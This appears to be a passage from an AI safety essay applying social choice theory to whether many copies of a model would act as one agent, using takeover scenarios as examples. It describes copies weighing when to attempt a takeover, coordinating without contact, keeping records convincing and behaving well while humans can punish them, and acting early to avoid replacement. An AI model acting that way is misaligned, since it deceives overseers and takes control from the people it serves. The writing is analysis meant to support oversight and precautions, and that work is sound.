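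They could both gain from a contract in which John gives up his veto on moving from mushroom to anchovy and David gives up his on moving from anchovy to pepperoni. If they randomise whether each promise applies, with the right probabilities, they will end up with anchovy as often as before, but with mushroom less often and pepperoni more often. The general argument is that members who each maximise utility have an incentive to keep making such contracts until the group maximises a single utility function.

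If this is right, a population of copies could become one agent even though its members started out wanting different things. Copies that deal openly with one another might be unusually good at making and keeping such contracts. But the argument assumes that the bargaining doesn't break down and that the members have the same beliefs about which offers will come. It also doesn't determine which contract they will sign, so an analyst could expect a single agent without knowing what it would want. Thornley objects that *Why Not Subagents?* considers only one way for a group with gaps to decide, a short-sighted rule under which the group refuses every swap it doesn't strictly prefer. A group that followed his policy instead could avoid waste and keep its gaps.

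A group's voting rule affects how it may fail to behave like one agent. Majority voting can produce a cycle even when each member's preferences are consistent. A unanimity rule can't, but it often leaves the group with no preference between two options. A group without cycles may therefore still fail to behave like one agent, because it may lack preferences.

#### How much coherence would establish

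Even if the coherence arguments succeeded completely, they would leave much unsettled. Adam Bales rejects three claims needed to predict AI behaviour from these arguments. As Riley Harris summarises them, the claims are that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding it means maximising expected utility, and that people can predict what an expected utility maximiser will do. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) adds that maximising expected utility may take too much computation to be worthwhile.

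The third claim fails because, as *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) mentions, expected utility can describe any behaviour if utilities attach to whole histories of actions. A copy that trades A for C, C for B and B for A, paying each time, maximises utility if it values that exact series of trades most. To predict that an AI will gather resources or resist shutdown, an analyst has to know that the AI cares about results in the world. The commenter who supplied the proof about cycles agreed with Thornley on this, and held that anyone arguing for AI risk must separately explain why an AI would be goal-directed. There may be good explanations, such as training on long tasks, but they don't follow from the theorems.

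Existing measurements can't show whether models have complete preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticizes developers for collecting human preference data through forced choices, which leave people no way to answer that two options are incomparable. Mazeika and colleagues also forced their models to choose, and the answers they interpreted as indifference could equally have come from preferential gaps. A researcher could turn Thornley's extra dollar into an easy test by improving one option slightly and asking again in both orders. An indifferent model should now choose the improved option each time, whereas a model with a gap might still pick whichever comes first.

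### What a transitive majority preference leaves out

Most real populations will be less uniform than the ideal case. Their majority preference, even if transitive, only ranks the options, and an agent with goals needs more than a ranking.

#### Strength of preference and risk

As Mazeika and colleagues note, any set of utilities in the right order will fit a ranking, so copies with the same ranking can still disagree about when to attempt a takeover. Suppose three copies all rank a successful takeover first, continued human control second and a failed takeover last, with a utility of 100 for the best outcome and 0 for the worst. If they value human control at 20, 50 and 90, the first favours an attempt when the chance of success exceeds 20%, the second when it exceeds 50% and the third when it exceeds 90%.

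The copies could never produce a cycle over these outcomes, but how likely success must be before they act depends on their decision rule. Under majority rule, they attempt a takeover once the chance of success passes 50%. If any copy can start an attempt that commits the others, 20% is enough, and if they need unanimity, they wait for 90%. An observer who knew only that the copies agreed could not predict which threshold applies.

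In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about how a group could take strengths of preference into account. If every member maximises expected utility, the group does too, and the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever all its members are, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant. With equal weights, the three copies would act once the chance of success exceeded about 53%, the average of their thresholds.

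If the copies have identical utilities, any positive weights produce the same utility function on a different scale, so the group evaluates every gamble as each member does. This is the most favorable case for treating the group as one agent, and it needs no special voting rule as long as the copies also share their beliefs.

Harsanyi's theorem is of limited help once the copies' utilities differ, because it assumes that the group maximises expected utility and doesn't show that any actual group does. Groups that vote by majority often don't, as the earlier cycle over gambles P, Q and R showed. Weighting the copies' utilities equally would rank those gambles R-Q-P, and tripling the first copy's weight would reverse the order. Someone has to choose the weights, and the copies' shared training need not determine them.

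#### Beliefs

Harsanyi's gambles have known probabilities, but copies usually have to estimate the odds, and their estimates may differ. In 1995 the economist Philippe Mongin showed that if members differ sufficiently in both their utilities and their probabilities, a group that maximises expected utility with its own probabilities can respect every unanimous preference only by adopting the preferences of one member.

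A group without cycles can still be hard to treat as one agent, because its members can agree on a choice for incompatible reasons. For example, two copies might be choosing between rewriting a program and making a modest repair. The first cares only about speed and is 90% sure that the rewrite will make the program faster but no simpler. The second cares only about simplicity and is 90% sure that the rewrite will make the program simpler but no faster. Each values the rewrite at 90 out of 100 and the repair at 60, so both vote to rewrite. But a group that averaged their probabilities and their utilities would value the rewrite at only 50 and choose the repair. Different weights would make the group choose the rewrite, but according to Mongin's theorem, no set of weights that gives both copies some influence will match their shared preference in every choice.

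The impossibility result requires members to differ in both their beliefs and their utility functions, so it may not apply to copies of one model. If the copies share a utility function and differ only in their beliefs, a group that averages their probabilities can maximise expected utility and respect every unanimous choice. Exact copies working towards one common result would share a utility function in this way, but copies working for different users might not.

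Averaging the copies' probabilities still causes problems when new evidence arrives. One copy puts the chance of a bug at 80% and another at 20%, for an average of 50%. A test gives a positive result 80% of the time if there is a bug and 20% of the time if there isn't. After a positive result, the first copy should move to about 94% and the second to 50%, which averages 72%. A single agent that started at 50% would move to 80%. To match it, the group would have to give more weight to the copy that had thought a positive result more likely. Copies with the same weights could avoid this problem by sharing all their information, since they would probably draw the same conclusions from it. However, Anthropic's groups of four often voted wrongly because they failed to share all their information.

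#### Acting together

Agreement about what would be best does not ensure that anyone acts on it. For example, 100 copies might all want a plan to succeed, but the plan needs at least 60 of them to act at the same moment, and each would rather do nothing than take part in a failure. All of them will act if each expects the others to act, but none will if each expects the others to hold back. The copies have the same utilities in both cases, so an observer can't predict what will happen from their preferences alone.

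Copies have an advantage over people here, because a copy can ask itself what it would do in the others' place and expect them to reach the same answer if they see the same situation. In Anthropic's experiment, 18 of 30 agents picked the same name for a branch without any contact, a share that would barely be enough in this example. The advantage depends on similar contexts, so a developer could weaken it by giving copies different information or limiting their communication. This is one reason the easy coordination Hubinger describes doesn't follow from shared weights alone.

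#### Time and new versions

A majority preference describes one population at one time. Developers replace models every few months and, as in Cotra's scenario, may keep training a model while it works. Condorcet's three rankings can then appear in successive versions. The first version could rank three projects A-B-C, the second B-C-A and the third C-A-B. Each version is consistent, and so is every population of its copies, but the second version drops A for B and the third drops B for C. A fourth version with the first version's ranking would go back to A.

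Hubinger's fourth reason for expecting homogeneity, that each system will help build the next, would prevent this if misaligned systems managed to pass on their goals. He also suggested that an AI has less reason to avoid replacement if its successor will have similar goals. Copies that expected a successor with different goals would presumably have a reason to act early, even if they were unlikely to succeed. Whether a population waits therefore depends partly on how similar successive versions are. The preferences of two Gemma models had a near-zero correlation, which suggests that belonging to the same model family does little to guarantee similarity, though this result covers only one kind of question.

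### Whether cycles were ever the obstacle

Someone could accept all of this and still think that the discussion of voting was beside the point. A cycle certainly offers people no protection when every option in it is bad for them. Take three copies with these rankings of three takeover plans and the status quo:

| Copy | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | plan 1 | plan 2 | plan 3 | status quo |
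| 2 | plan 2 | plan 3 | plan 1 | status quo |
| 3 | plan 3 | plan 1 | plan 2 | status quo |

The majority preferences over the plans form Condorcet's cycle, but all three copies prefer any of the plans to the status quo. If one copy starts on plan 2, the others would rather help than stop it. Cotra's argument has this structure, since she expects copies with almost any goals to prefer taking control. It would therefore be a serious mistake to conclude from the cycle that the copies are harmless.

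A group also doesn't need consistent goals to do great damage. Cotra herself gives the 2008 financial crisis as an example of what happens when many investors underestimate the same risk. Nobody wanted the crisis, and nobody could have predicted it from investors' preferences as a group. Anthropic's agents that sent 2.4 million requests to an overloaded system did something similar on a small scale. Copies of one model may be especially prone to such failures because they tend to make the same mistake at the same time.

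Many groups also act without voting. A company follows its managers, and a swarm of AI agents may follow an orchestrating agent that divides up the work. If the others reliably comply, the leader's preferences become the group's, and the group has a cycle only if the leader's preferences contain one. Arrow would call such a leader a dictator, but a developer who builds a swarm doesn't need to be fair to its members. Assigning roles can have a similar effect. If one copy decides about security, another about spending and a third about staffing, only one copy makes each decision, although the decisions may be inconsistent with each other.

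These are good objections to treating Condorcet's paradox as a safeguard, and they show that a population can be dangerous without being anything like one agent. They are less effective as a defence of unified-agent reasoning, which is usually used to predict more than a single harmful act. In Cotra's scenario, the copies keep their records convincing, behave well while humans can still punish them, and act when their chances are good. That requires many successive decisions that serve the same end. Copies that agreed only in disliking the status quo might start on plan 1, switch to plan 3 because two of them preferred it, and then switch to plan 2, losing time and risking discovery with each change. A leader could hold them to one plan, but only while the others continued to comply.

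Whether a group has consistent goals also affects which precautions will work. Limiting how many requests each agent can send would probably stop a swarm from overloading a system by accident, but agents that kept wanting to bring the system down would look for another way. Shutting down the leader can halt a group whose members were only following instructions, but if the members are copies that all hold the leader's ranking, another copy can take its place.
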